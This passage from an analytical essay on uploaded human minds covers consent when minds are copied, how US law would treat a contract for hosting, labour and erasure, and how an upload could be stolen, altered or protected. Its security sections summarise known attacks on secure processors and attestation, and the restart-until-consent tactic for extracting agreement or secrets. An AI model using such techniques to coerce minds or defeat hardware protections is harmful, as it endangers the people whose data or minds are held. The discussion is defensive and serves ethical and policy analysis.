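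Debt can also turn into bondage if the host sets the rent and the worker can't move to another host, because the host can then raise the rent so high that the worker never gets free. If the worker is a new person, they could also ask why they owe anything for someone else's retirement.

### Choosing whoever says yes

Ordinary employers who offer terrible terms struggle to find staff, which gives workers some protection. Copying removes most of it. If one person in 10,000 would accept a year of unpaid work followed by erasure, and a company asks 50,000 people, the chance that at least one accepts is

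$$1 - 0.9999^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Once a person consents, the company can copy them as often as it likes. Hanson similarly notes that copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector. Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent can't reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult, partly because an unusually compliant person could create an enormous exploited underclass of their own copies.

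A host can also choose when to copy an upload. Suppose an upload agrees to a task only 1% of the time, depending on its mood and how someone phrases the question. A host that restarts it 1,000 times with different wording will get about ten agreements. The host can save the upload's state just after one of them, start all its workers from that state, and erase the refusals. Each worker would sincerely remember agreeing. But that agreement is very weak evidence that the person is willing, because almost anyone might say yes once in 1,000 attempts.

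qntm's online short story "Lena" (2021), written as an encyclopedia article, shows how this could go wrong even when the first consent is valid. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, agrees to a scan that leaves his body unharmed. When researchers first run the upload, it asks them to stop after a few minutes, and they do. For years, other laboratories need Acevedo's permission to copy the file. Then people begin sharing it without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to control it. Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted.

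The file stays popular partly because the researchers made it before Acevedo knew what people would do to uploads. Each copy therefore wakes up cheerful and eager to help, whereas most later uploads wake up terrified. Operators also tell the copies a false date, chosen by experiment to make them as cooperative as possible, and say that the biological Acevedo is alive and enjoying his retirement.

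In the story, Acevedo's consent to the original scan meets a reasonable standard, but it doesn't cover the later uses. The copies' cooperation doesn't make up for this because it depends on lies. The first operators let the upload stop its run as a courtesy, but nothing required later operators to do the same.

"Lena" is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what real hosts would do. qntm later wrote a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading", and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)* reads it as a story about slavery and labour rights. The same commenter finds it odd that operators have to win over each upload every time they start it, when they could do so once and save the result. Saving the result would be the obvious shortcut for a real host, and every later copy would then inherit an agreement that only one copy had made.

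### What existing proposals would allow

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge's summary, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Applied to human emulations, this rules out forcing a worker to labour for a year and then erasing them. But Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup will replace it, although current views on self-experimentation would forbid it. According to Gizmodo, he has also asked whether emulations have a right to run in real time, which clause 2 doesn't guarantee.

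Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose, for digital minds in general, that nobody should make an AI capable of informed consent work without it. They also say that consent isn't enough, and that people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. Earlier saved states of a mind could review and veto later changes to it. This would restrict clause 4 considerably, because the company couldn't make a worker more obedient and then rely on the obedient version's approval.

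John Danaher and Sven Nyholm address a technology that already exists, AI programs that imitate particular people. Danaher's blog introduces their principle in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024). They argue that making and using a duplicate is permissible if five conditions hold:

1. The person it copies gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
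2. It has at least some positive value.
3. People who deal with it know that it's a duplicate.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

The conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a duplicate that fails one isn't necessarily wrong. Danaher and Nyholm think the fourth is the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. They also think the original person should always be able to withdraw consent and have to renew it if the duplicate's form or use changes.

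This works reasonably well for a chatbot, which probably has no interests of its own, but badly for an upload after a destructive scan, because the only person whose consent counts is dead. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that little might change if duplicates were more complete, but a conscious duplicate would change whose consent is needed.

None of these authors discusses the example contract, so the verdicts in the table are inferences.

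| Clause | Sandberg | Bostrom and Shulman | Danaher and Nyholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan | Unclear, since it resembles assisted suicide with unknown odds | Allowed with informed consent | Allowed with informed consent |
| 2. Hosting | Allowed, but the duty of care might outlast the 20 years | Allowed if the upload is likely to have a good life | Allowed if the other conditions hold |
| 3. Work and erasure | Not allowed without the worker's consent, and doubtful with it | Work allowed only if each worker consents and isn't miserable, and the company should store the worker's final state | Doubtful, because nobody can withdraw consent after the scan |
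| 4. Changes | Not allowed if they would wrong a human | Allowed with safeguards, such as a veto for an earlier saved state | Needs fresh consent, which the dead customer can't give |

Newer work still concerns the kind of digital duplicates Danaher and Nyholm discuss. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) assesses them by harm and proportionality, with different standards for uses such as medicine and entertainment. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* combines Danaher and Nyholm's conditions with enforceable legal rights. Neither settles who could enforce those rights for an upload whose original is dead.

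### What safeguards would cost

The most direct fix for clause 3 is to ask each worker for fresh consent when they wake up. The company would have to tell them the truth about their situation and give them somewhere to live if they refused, since nobody can freely refuse a job when the alternative is erasure. There would also need to be a limit on how many instances the company could start, or it could keep starting them until 100 said yes.

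In the previous section's example, hosting costs $100,000 a year, labour is worth $1 million, and the company makes $88 million before paying for the scan. If the company is allowed to start only 100 workers, half refuse, and each refuser gets a year of hosting, its balance falls to $38 million. But the workers are identical when they wake up, so they will probably nearly all give the same answer if asked in the same way. The company therefore risks having no workforce after paying for the scan. It could limit the loss by asking one instance first and starting the others only if that one agreed.

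A right to stop would protect workers who agree and later change their minds. If a worker leaves after three months of training, the company has spent $25,000 on hosting and received nothing. Hosting them for the other nine months would cost $75,000, or about $7,500 if the company ran them for one hour in ten. The company can afford this when labour is valuable. But the right does little to protect workers if they can exercise it only by asking the company.

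An independent guardian could take the request instead. The guardian would need to see the company's logs, speak to workers privately, and have the power to stop a run. If a human guardian spends an hour a week on each worker at $100 an hour, 100 workers cost $520,000 a year. That's trivial next to $88 million, but it's more than half of the company's $880,000 profit in the earlier case where labour is cheap. Weekly visits would also be too rare for a worker running at 1,000 times human speed, who would experience about 19 years between them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access, report any crimes, and then discard its other memories of the inspection.

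Chomanski's argument gives a reason to take guardians seriously: whether it's permissible to create someone very vulnerable depends on how others can be expected to treat them. He imagines a genie who offers to bring a frozen embryo to life, on condition that a man controls a device that can alter the child's personality or kill them. Accepting seems fine in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, and clearly wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, how people can be expected to act depends on institutions, and Chomanski thinks several competing ones would protect emulations better than a single central one. A choice of guardians and a right to move to another host would fit this, although every additional party with access to an upload is another possible source of leaks.

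Limiting erasure is probably the cheapest safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending around 0.1% of the cost of running AI systems on storing their final states. Hosting a worker today would cost an estimated $200 million a year, and 0.1% of that is $200,000. Storing an upload's 1.3 petabytes would take about $26,000 in disks at an assumed $20 per terabyte, so the budget would cover several copies. However, storage only makes it possible to restart the worker and doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

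The customer would have to negotiate all these terms before the scan, when the workers don't yet exist and only the customer can refuse to sign. But a customer who expects to be the retired instance would benefit from giving up the workers' protections in exchange for a better retirement. The workers therefore need their own guardian in those negotiations.

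## What present law would make of such a contract

No court seems to have ruled on an uploaded mind, and no current statute appears to mention one. A judge ruling on the example contract would have to fit the upload into an existing category, and would first ask whether it is a person or a thing. The answers below apply to the United States unless another country is named, and several vary by state.

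### Why an upload would start out as a thing

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights or owe duties. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls this the orthodox theory and points out that it doesn't depend on biology. Under American law, corporations and ships are persons, but courts have refused to recognize chimpanzees and elephants as persons. Liebman also describes a newer "bundle theory", in which personhood is a cluster of abilities and protections, such as making contracts, suing, owning property and not being property. A person doesn't need all of these; a baby can't make a contract or commit a crime, but can sue through a guardian.

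No court has recognized an AI as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never released any documents, and Liebman thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

One way an upload could argue for personhood is to claim that it is the customer, who was already a person. But most US states consider someone dead once all functions of their entire brain have irreversibly stopped, and a brain in slices meets that test. The customer's marriage then ends and their property passes to their heirs. A court that accepted the upload's claim would have to reverse all this and decide which of 101 instances owned the customer's house.

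The upload could instead claim to be a new person. American courts have no general test for personhood. In *Three Prong Bundle Theory*, Martin describes how judges have often reasoned in a circle, finding that something is a person because it can sue, when only persons can sue. For uploads and other entities, Martin proposes asking whether the entity can understand and choose to exercise a right, whether it can meet the duties that come with the right, and whether a court could make it face the consequences if it didn't. An accurate upload should pass the first part easily, because it would understand whatever the customer understood. It might do worse on the third, because a court can't do much to a defendant with copies in other countries.

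No court has adopted Martin's test, and the support it draws from *Cruzan* looks weak. That 1990 Supreme Court case concerned an unconscious patient's right to refuse treatment, and nobody in it doubted that the patient was a person.

Some states have already tried to block the second argument. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, after a legislator warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and robot brothels. The wording of these laws matters because an upload is arguably neither artificial intelligence nor an inanimate object. Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation* and Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) reproduce the first two bans, and FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarizes the law Tennessee enacted in April 2026.

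| State | What the law provides | Would it cover an upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | No personhood for "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects" | Arguable, since neither term has a definition in the section |
| North Dakota (2023) | A general definition of "person" for reading state statutes | Unclear |
| Utah (2024) | Courts and the legislature may not recognize personhood in AI or inanimate objects, and a "human being" is a member of *Homo sapiens* | Probably |
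| Tennessee (2026) | In the state code, "person" excludes AI, algorithms, any "software program", hardware and machines | Almost certainly |

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts all four as bans. Liebman doesn't count North Dakota's, because legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. Tennessee's law is also a definition, so it may leave judges some room when they apply judge-made law instead of the state code.

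Legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Recent ones in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare that AI systems aren't conscious. If a court applied such a law to uploads, it might have to ignore any evidence that the upload in the case could suffer. AI Frontiers argues that these bills are premature and hard to undo, but it takes seriously one worry behind them, that a company could create large numbers of voters by copying. Giving each of the customer's 101 instances a vote would be a bad idea, but a law could deny them the vote without denying them every other right.

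An upload might get some protection without being a legal person. Animals aren't legal persons in any US state, but every state punishes cruelty to them. No state has made it a crime to torture an upload, but even Utah probably could, because its ban on legal personhood covers animals as well as AI, and its animal cruelty laws remain in force.

### Clause 1: the scan

If the company scans a living customer, it kills them, and consent is no defence to homicide in any US state. Oregon's assisted-dying law wouldn't cover the scan, because it allows only drugs that patients take themselves. A court would therefore refuse to enforce clause 1 as written. If the scan began after legal death, clause 1 would be much more like an ordinary body donation, and a court might well accept it.

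The company would then own the disks that hold the scan file, but its rights in the file itself are less clear. A scan is a mechanical record of facts, so it probably lacks the originality that US copyright requires, though the company could still protect it as a trade secret.

The customer's family would have trouble claiming the copies as property. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), doctors used cells from John Moore's spleen to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. California's Supreme Court held that Moore couldn't sue them for taking his property, but could sue them for not disclosing their research and financial interests. A company that hid its plans for the copies from a Californian customer would risk a similar lawsuit, at least if a doctor was involved.

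If the company went bankrupt, its creditors would probably treat the file as an asset. In 2025, the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data through a bankruptcy court for $305 million. Regulators and states objected, and the buyer promised to keep to the existing privacy policy. An uploaded mind might also object to its own sale, an issue the 23andMe case did not raise.

Privacy law may also be relevant. Colorado passed the first US law on neural data in 2024, and Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five such state laws by mid-2026. Delaware passed a sixth in September. There is no federal equivalent, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*, and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers neural data only in medical settings.

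These laws are much better suited to headsets than to brain scans. California defines neural data as information from measuring nervous system activity, as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains. A connectome made from a dead brain records only structure, because there is no activity left to measure. It might therefore not count as neural data in California, however detailed it is, while readings from a meditation headset would. Colorado's broader category of "biological data" includes measurements of a person's neural properties, but it applies only when someone uses or intends to use the data for identification. Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* notes that the four states it compared all define neural data differently.

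Delaware's new rules take effect in January 2027. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company may then sell sensitive data, which will include neural data, only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer asked for, and only with notice and consent. That would usefully limit the sale of scan files, but the act covers only companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 Delaware consumers, or 5,000 if more than 20% of their revenue comes from selling personal data. A company holding scans of as many people as Alcor has preserved, about 250, would fall below both thresholds if it handled no one else's data.

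Death causes a further problem, because privacy laws generally give rights only to living people. HIPAA does protect a patient's records for 50 years after death, but an uploading company might not be the kind of medical organization it covers.

Chile has gone furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company that makes brain-reading headsets, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

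The remedy in Girardi's case, deleting his recordings, protected him, but if a court ordered a company to delete an upload's data, the upload would be erased. An upload would more often need its data kept and running, which privacy laws don't provide for.

### Clause 2: the hosting

Clause 2 is the most ordinary part of the contract and the part a court would most readily enforce. A company that accepts something valuable and in return promises a service for 20 years has to provide that service or pay damages.

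Marinotti and Lubin (2024), in *The Law Of The Upload*, are more pessimistic. They test current law against *Upload*, a 2020 Amazon comedy series in which dying people pay a company called Horizen to run them in a digital afterlife. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a short version of their article, they point out that the customers can't negotiate. The hero accepts Horizen's terms of service while dying on a hospital gurney. After that, he can't own property, make contracts or earn money, and he has no legal remedy if Horizen breaks its promises. His girlfriend holds the account, so she controls what he wears and eats.

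The contract is a standard form that the customer can only accept or refuse, which lawyers call a contract of adhesion. Marinotti and Lubin argue that California courts would enforce it. Before striking down a contract, those courts look for overly harsh or one-sided terms as well as a large imbalance in bargaining power. Marinotti and Lubin think a court that didn't regard uploads as persons wouldn't count their mistreatment as harsh.

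This seems too pessimistic about the contract, though not about the upload's position. California courts assess whether a contract was unconscionable as of the time the parties made it, when the customer was a living person with full legal rights. A court could find the exchange one-sided, because the customer gave up their body and labour for a service with no guaranteed speed or start date. California courts also use a sliding scale, so very unfair pressure makes up for terms that are only moderately harsh. A dying customer with one available supplier is close to the extreme case of pressure. The court could then strike out clauses 3 and 4 and leave the company bound by clause 2.

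When a person dies, their claims under a contract usually pass to their estate, so the customer's executor could sue if the company stopped hosting the upload five years into a 20-year contract. If another company would take over for $100,000 a year, the estate could claim about $1.5 million for the remaining 15 years. That money would belong to the estate, and the executor has a duty to the heirs, not to the upload. If the company offered $1 million to settle, the executor might reasonably accept, and the heirs wouldn't have to spend any of it on hosting.

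### Clause 3: the work and the erasure

If the workers were biological humans, clause 3 would be plainly illegal. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1865, bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States, except as punishment for a crime. Most of the Constitution restricts only governments, but this amendment also applies to private companies.

The customer's signature wouldn't make the clause enforceable. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court distinguished workers who agree to work off a debt but can quit at any time, owing at most damages, from those who are forced to keep working. The latter are in servitude even though they agreed to the work at the start. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the court held that the criminal laws against involuntary servitude apply only where there is physical or legal coercion. Erasing anyone who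 stopped working would presumably count as such coercion.

It is doubtful whether the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery would protect a digital mind. In the closest case, the animal rights group PETA and others sued SeaWorld in a federal court in California in 2011 on behalf of five orcas, arguing that keeping them to perform was slavery. The court dismissed the case in 2012 because it read the amendment as covering only humans. It relied partly on the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), in which the Supreme Court remarked that the word "involuntary" can apply only to human beings. It also reasoned that the amendment's exception for punishing crimes makes sense only for beings that courts can convict.

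An upload could answer some of this because, unlike an orca, it would understand what a labour contract is, could refuse one, and could in principle stand trial. The judges of 1873 had no reason to consider anything between a human and an animal. It would also be awkward for a company to reply that the workers are its property, because the people the amendment freed had legally been property too. Liebman describes an 1859 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a person when she was accused of stealing mail, though she was still her owner's property. An upload would be in much the same position if its host could own it while a court held it responsible for crimes.

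The company's best response is that everyone involved in passing the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865 knew that enslaved people were human beings. A judge who extended the amendment to software would be deciding a question its drafters never considered. International law has a similar gap, since the 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of "a person" over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership.

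A trial court today would probably side with the company. The SeaWorld ruling doesn't bind other courts, though, and the argument is much stronger for a human upload than for an orca. State bans on personhood wouldn't settle the matter, because the federal Constitution overrides state law.

California law currently defines murder as the unlawful killing of a human being or a fetus, and a court would be very unlikely to stretch a criminal statute to cover erasing a worker that is a program. The erasures could therefore be legal even if clause 3 is unenforceable as a contract.

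California's law on digital replicas offers another way to attack the clause. Legislators passed it in 2024, as AB 2602, to protect performers from studios that might use AI copies of them. Under California Labor Code's *Labor Code section 927*, a contract term is unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It allows a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness to do work they would otherwise have done in person.
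2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of how the other side will use the replica.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a signed document, nor a union agreement that covers replicas.

Clause 3 meets the second condition because it mentions only "a year's work", and it would meet the third if the customer signed without a lawyer. The first condition is harder to meet. The statute defines a digital replica as a highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as an individual's voice or visual appearance, in a medium such as a recording or transmission. A worker who appeared in films with the customer's face would qualify, but one who wrote contracts with no face or voice would not. The company could also argue that a dying customer wouldn't otherwise have done the work in person. Even if the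 first condition is met, the company can avoid the section by describing the work or making sure the customer has a lawyer.

California's companion law on replicas of dead people expands the existing limits on using a dead personality's voice or likeness, according to Perkins Coie. New York also expanded its digital replica rules in 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Laws Regulating AI in Entertainment Industry* (2025). The laws in both states address how a copy looks and sounds to an audience, and neither state has a rule about what happens to the copy.

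The company might also get less from the workers than it expects. In *Upload*, Horizen owns whatever its residents create. Marinotti and Lubin compare this to a 2020 case in Shenzhen, China, where a court found that an article by an AI program could have copyright and gave the rights to Tencent, which created the program. But the US Copyright Office registers only works by human authors, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court agreed that an AI can't be an author. If American courts treated an upload the same way, a novel it wrote on its own would have no copyright, and the company couldn't stop anyone from copying it once it was published. So a company that hires out its uploads as novelists would have a financial reason to argue that they are human. It could still make money from work it delivers privately to a client, such as legal advice or software, where copyright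 matters less.

### Clause 4: changes to the software

Companies routinely reserve the right to update their software, and a court that saw the upload as a program might enforce clause 4 with little scrutiny. The estate's best argument in California would be that every contract carries a duty of good faith. A company that promised to host a particular person and then altered their character until they were someone else has arguably not delivered what it sold. This argument protects the hosted instance to some extent but gives the workers very little protection, since nobody bought them as a service.

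Vermont has a law that sounds much closer to the problem. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which took effect on 18 May, recognizes each individual's rights to be protected from unauthorized neurotechnological changes to "mental functions critical to personality" and to change their decisions about neurotechnology. Read generously, these rights would restrict clause 4 and let a worker withdraw from clause 3.

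They probably won't have that effect any time soon. The act doesn't define "individual" or "neurotechnology" and sets no penalties. In February, Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) described a version that would have let people sue, but the final text has no such provision. A state advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions and further protections. The company could also reply that the customer authorized the changes by signing clause 4.

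### Who could act for the upload

The customer can't simply appoint someone to look after the upload. A power of attorney ends when the person who gave it dies. A court can appoint a guardian for a child or an adult who can't make decisions, but only because the law already treats them as persons. An executor can enforce the contract, but usually closes the estate within a few years.

A trust is probably the best tool available. Liebman notes that animals can benefit from property in a trust even though they aren't persons, and many US states also allow trusts for a purpose with no legal beneficiary. The customer could leave money to a trustee to keep the upload running, and name a second person who could take the trustee to court. Under the model law that many states have adopted, such a trust lasts at most 21 years, which is just long enough for clause 2 if the hosting starts promptly.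 If the company waited 11 years for cheaper hardware, the trust would expire about halfway through the hosting.

The trust would own money and contract rights, but it couldn't give the upload rights of its own. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that AI agents might run a corporation, because the personhood bans don't address who may run one. An upload could perhaps control money this way, but it would still need a human to set up the corporation, and the corporation couldn't claim that someone had enslaved it.

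A legislature could solve the problem more directly by giving every upload a guardian from the moment it starts running. New Zealand has recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person, and its statute creates an office to speak for the river, with one holder chosen by the river's Māori tribes and one by the government. A similar law for uploads would have to settle whether one guardian could represent all 101 instances, given their conflicting interests.

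## How an uploaded mind could be stolen, altered or protected

To protect an upload, a guardian would have to find out what happens on the host's machines, which would be difficult. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, points out that anyone with access to those machines could erase or change an upload's mental states, or copy the upload undetectably.

### What there is to attack

An attacker could go after the scan file, a running instance, or the secrets the person knows.

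| Target | What an attacker could do | Would the upload notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan file | Copy it, sell it, or start unlicensed instances | No, because copying leaves the original unchanged |
| Running instance | Edit its memories or wishes | Perhaps not, if the edit also removes any suspicion |
| Running instance | Slow it down or pause it | Only by checking a clock the attacker doesn't control |
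| Running instance | Isolate it and fake its messages from family | Only if the fakes are poor |
| Running instance | Delete it | No |
| Secrets and credentials | Get passwords, or things other people told the person in confidence | Not if the attacker questions a stolen copy |

Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Copies of the same mind might also earn their living from the skills stored in its file, so a single theft could ruin all of them.

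A host could restart an upload until it agreed to work, and a thief could use the same method to get secrets from a stolen copy. Suppose only one false story in 500 would persuade the customer to reveal a bank password. A thief who tries 2,000 stories, each on a fresh copy, has a 98% chance of getting it. The hosted instance would never learn that anyone had asked. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could use exact copies to find a mind's psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy.

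A person whose mind scan is stolen can't replace their mind the way they would replace a stolen password, so the scan stays useful for as long as someone can run it. A single leaked copy is also enough to start any number of instances, and each may be a person who suffers.

For now, hardware would limit what a thief could do with a stolen scan file, because running one upload would cost an estimated $200 million a year. But the thief could keep the file until the price fell. If it halved every 2.2 years, it would reach about $1,000 a year after 39 years. A scan file therefore has to stay secret for decades, quite possibly for longer than the company that made it survives.

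### Outside attackers and the host

An outside attacker has to break in and then get the data out, and the size of an upload helps the defender. Copying its 1.3 petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take 12 days. If the host capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, which is enough for a video call, it would take 33 years. The cap wouldn't stop an attacker from taking something as small as a password, or an employee from carrying out the disks.

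The host can copy or alter an upload without breaking in, because it owns the processors, sets the clock and supplies everything the upload sees and hears. In the example contract, the host would also profit from extra workers or more obedient ones. Ordinary security, which protects the host from outsiders, doesn't protect the upload from the host.

### Protecting a stored file

Encryption scrambles a file so nobody can read it without a key. With a good cipher and a 256-bit key, guessing the key is hopeless, so a thief who takes only the disks gets nothing usable. However, the thief can keep the scrambled file in case someone finds a flaw in the cipher, and the owner can't re-encrypt the stolen copy.

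An ordinary computer must also decrypt the upload before running it. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that encryption protects data in storage and in transit "but does nothing for data in use".

The key itself needs protection too. A customer could split it among trustees using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any three of five trustees recover a key $K$, choose random numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and define

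$$f(x) = K + a_1x + a_2x^2,$$

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. The first trustee gets $f(1)$, the second gets $f(2)$, and so on. Three of these values determine the curve and therefore $K$, while two are consistent with every possible key and reveal nothing about it. If each trustee independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%. With a single keyholder it would be 10%. The scheme also survives if two trustees lose their shares.

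But the trustees have to combine their shares to start the upload, and whoever controls the machine could then keep the key or copy the unscrambled mind. So the trustees need a way to check the machine first.

### Secure processors

Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the memory of programs inside it, using keys that the host's software never has. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which is a signed report of the software loaded at launch. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.

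An upload would need confidential computing across thousands of processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia has extended this protection to graphics processors and the links between them.

The trustees could release the key only to machines that attest to running an approved emulator. That emulator could limit each worker to a year and send the trustees a log of every change. The trustees would have to keep their own count of the workers, because a host might restore a machine to an earlier state in which its count was lower.

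Attestation doesn't show that the approved program is free of bugs. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of the field, excludes attacks through the protected program and attacks on the hardware.

Attacks on the hardware became much more practical in 2025, when researchers published several that use a small device placed between a computer's memory and the slot it plugs into. KU Leuven says the device for one of them, Battering RAM, costs less than 50 euros. Schneier says another, TEE.fail, defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Its discoverers, quoted by SecurityWeek, say it also breaks attestation for graphics processors.

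Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that a major cause is how these chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. Fixing this requires new hardware, and Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust fix is unrealistic.

These attacks require physical access to the machine. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that they are out of scope, and AMD has taken the same view. That may be reasonable for a customer mainly worried about hackers, but the host of an upload has physical access by default. The Hacker News (2025) names a rogue cloud provider as one possible attacker.

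Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that someone with full control of the host's software could forge attestation reports on the first generation of AMD server chips to use the company's current form of protection. A host with those chips could claim to have installed security updates that it hadn't.

Sakurai proposes that organizations issue certificates for the chips they manage, so that a customer can check who runs a machine as well as what software it runs. The check takes a few milliseconds. It stops an attacker from passing off a computer in their garage as one in a guarded data centre, but it depends on the organization being trustworthy. It would help an upload most if the uploading company rented machines from an independent data centre, because the company, which would profit from cheating, would have no physical access to the machines and would need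 the data centre's help to cheat.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would let a host run an upload without decrypting it. If $E(a)$ is the encrypted form of a number $a$, the host can use $E(a)$ and $E(b)$ to compute $E(a+b)$ and $E(ab)$ without learning $a$ or $b$. Any program can be built from additions and multiplications like these. Even a host with a device attached to the memory would see only encrypted numbers.

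Schneier describes such techniques as expensive and esoteric. The slowdown varies greatly by task, but a factor of thousands or more is common. It would be especially large for uploads, because an efficient emulator saves work by skipping idle synapses, and encryption would hide which synapses are idle. The straightforward emulator would cost about $4.4 billion a year to run at the rent assumed earlier. If encryption made it 10,000 times slower, running it at normal speed would cost $44 trillion a year, more than the US economy produces.

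Scrambling an upload so that the host can't read it also wouldn't stop the host from pausing it, deleting it, or copying it and running it twice. The host would gain little from a worker whose output it couldn't read, but the extra copy would presumably still have experiences.

### How an upload could check clauses 3 and 4

Clause 3 limits how many workers the company may run and for how long, so someone could check whether the company complies. Clause 4 sets no limits, so an upload could hope for at most an honest record of the changes.

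The upload couldn't verify any of this from the inside. An attestation report would reach it through virtual senses that the host controls, and nobody can check a digital signature in their head. The host could supply a checking program but could also tamper with it. Under clause 4, the host might also edit the upload to believe that all was well. Someone outside, such as a guardian with their own computer, has to do the checking.

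Open source software would make the guardian's job easier. An attestation contains a fingerprint of the program, which is of little use unless the guardian knows what the program does. If the emulator's code is public, independent programmers can look for a hidden command that alters memories, and anyone can build the program and confirm that the fingerprint matches. The scan file can stay private, but a public emulator would make a stolen copy easier to run. It also wouldn't show what the company was doing on other machines.

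An independent auditor could inspect those machines, talk to staff and read the electricity bill. Chomanski suggests monitoring energy use to find secret emulation labs. If an upload needs 4,500 processors that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, even one hidden upload would use 6.3 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. This test would become less useful as hardware improved, and it wouldn't detect edits or stored copies.

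Auditors can also be lazy, mistaken or corrupt. Chomanski cites several studies that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, which is part of the case for competing institutions. Uploads could hire protection agencies with their own earnings and switch if one did a bad job. The workers in clause 3 have no earnings, so the customer would have to hire an agency for them before the scan.

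### Why nobody can prove erasure

The company could copy a worker onto disks, put them in a cupboard, and then erase the worker while the guardian watches. Everything the guardian can observe on the company's machines would be the same as if no copy existed, so no test of those machines could reveal whether there was one. The disks would cost only about $26,000 at the price assumed earlier.

Cryptographers can prove that some devices have erased their old contents. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a test for small devices whose memory size is known. The tester sends enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for it back. A device that returns everything has no room left for its old contents. The test doesn't work if the device has extra memory or outside help, and a company can add memory by buying more disks.

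Some schemes can prove that information has been deleted, but they rely on storing it in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. They would not work for an upload stored as ordinary data on an ordinary computer.

The best practical way to make every copy of a worker unreadable is probably to destroy the encryption key. If every copy is encrypted and three of the five trustees destroy their shares of the key, all the copies become unreadable at once, even those on forgotten disks. The guardian still has to trust that nobody copied the key or the decrypted worker during its year of running. That trust depends on the secure processors, which have the weaknesses described above.

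Erasure also conflicts with the proposal to store each worker's final state so that someone could restart the worker later. Every stored state is another file that someone could steal, but encrypting the states and splitting their keys among trustees seems like a reasonable compromise.

### Eckersley and Sandberg on stealing computer time

The security of uploads could also matter to everyone else. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens, and seems closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

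They think emulation would generally be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would exist at the start. A larger first population would presumably be harder for any one upload to dominate.

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the security of emulation depends on property rights in processor time. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can largely enforce these rights, but expect it to be more destabilizing for geopolitics if processor time is easy to steal. Bostrom and Shulman describe how this could happen. An attacker could replace a population of digital minds with its own, keeping the hardware and taking over the production, whereas an army that massacres a human population destroys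 what those people would have produced. This makes attacking more attractive and gives states that fear an attack more reason to strike first.

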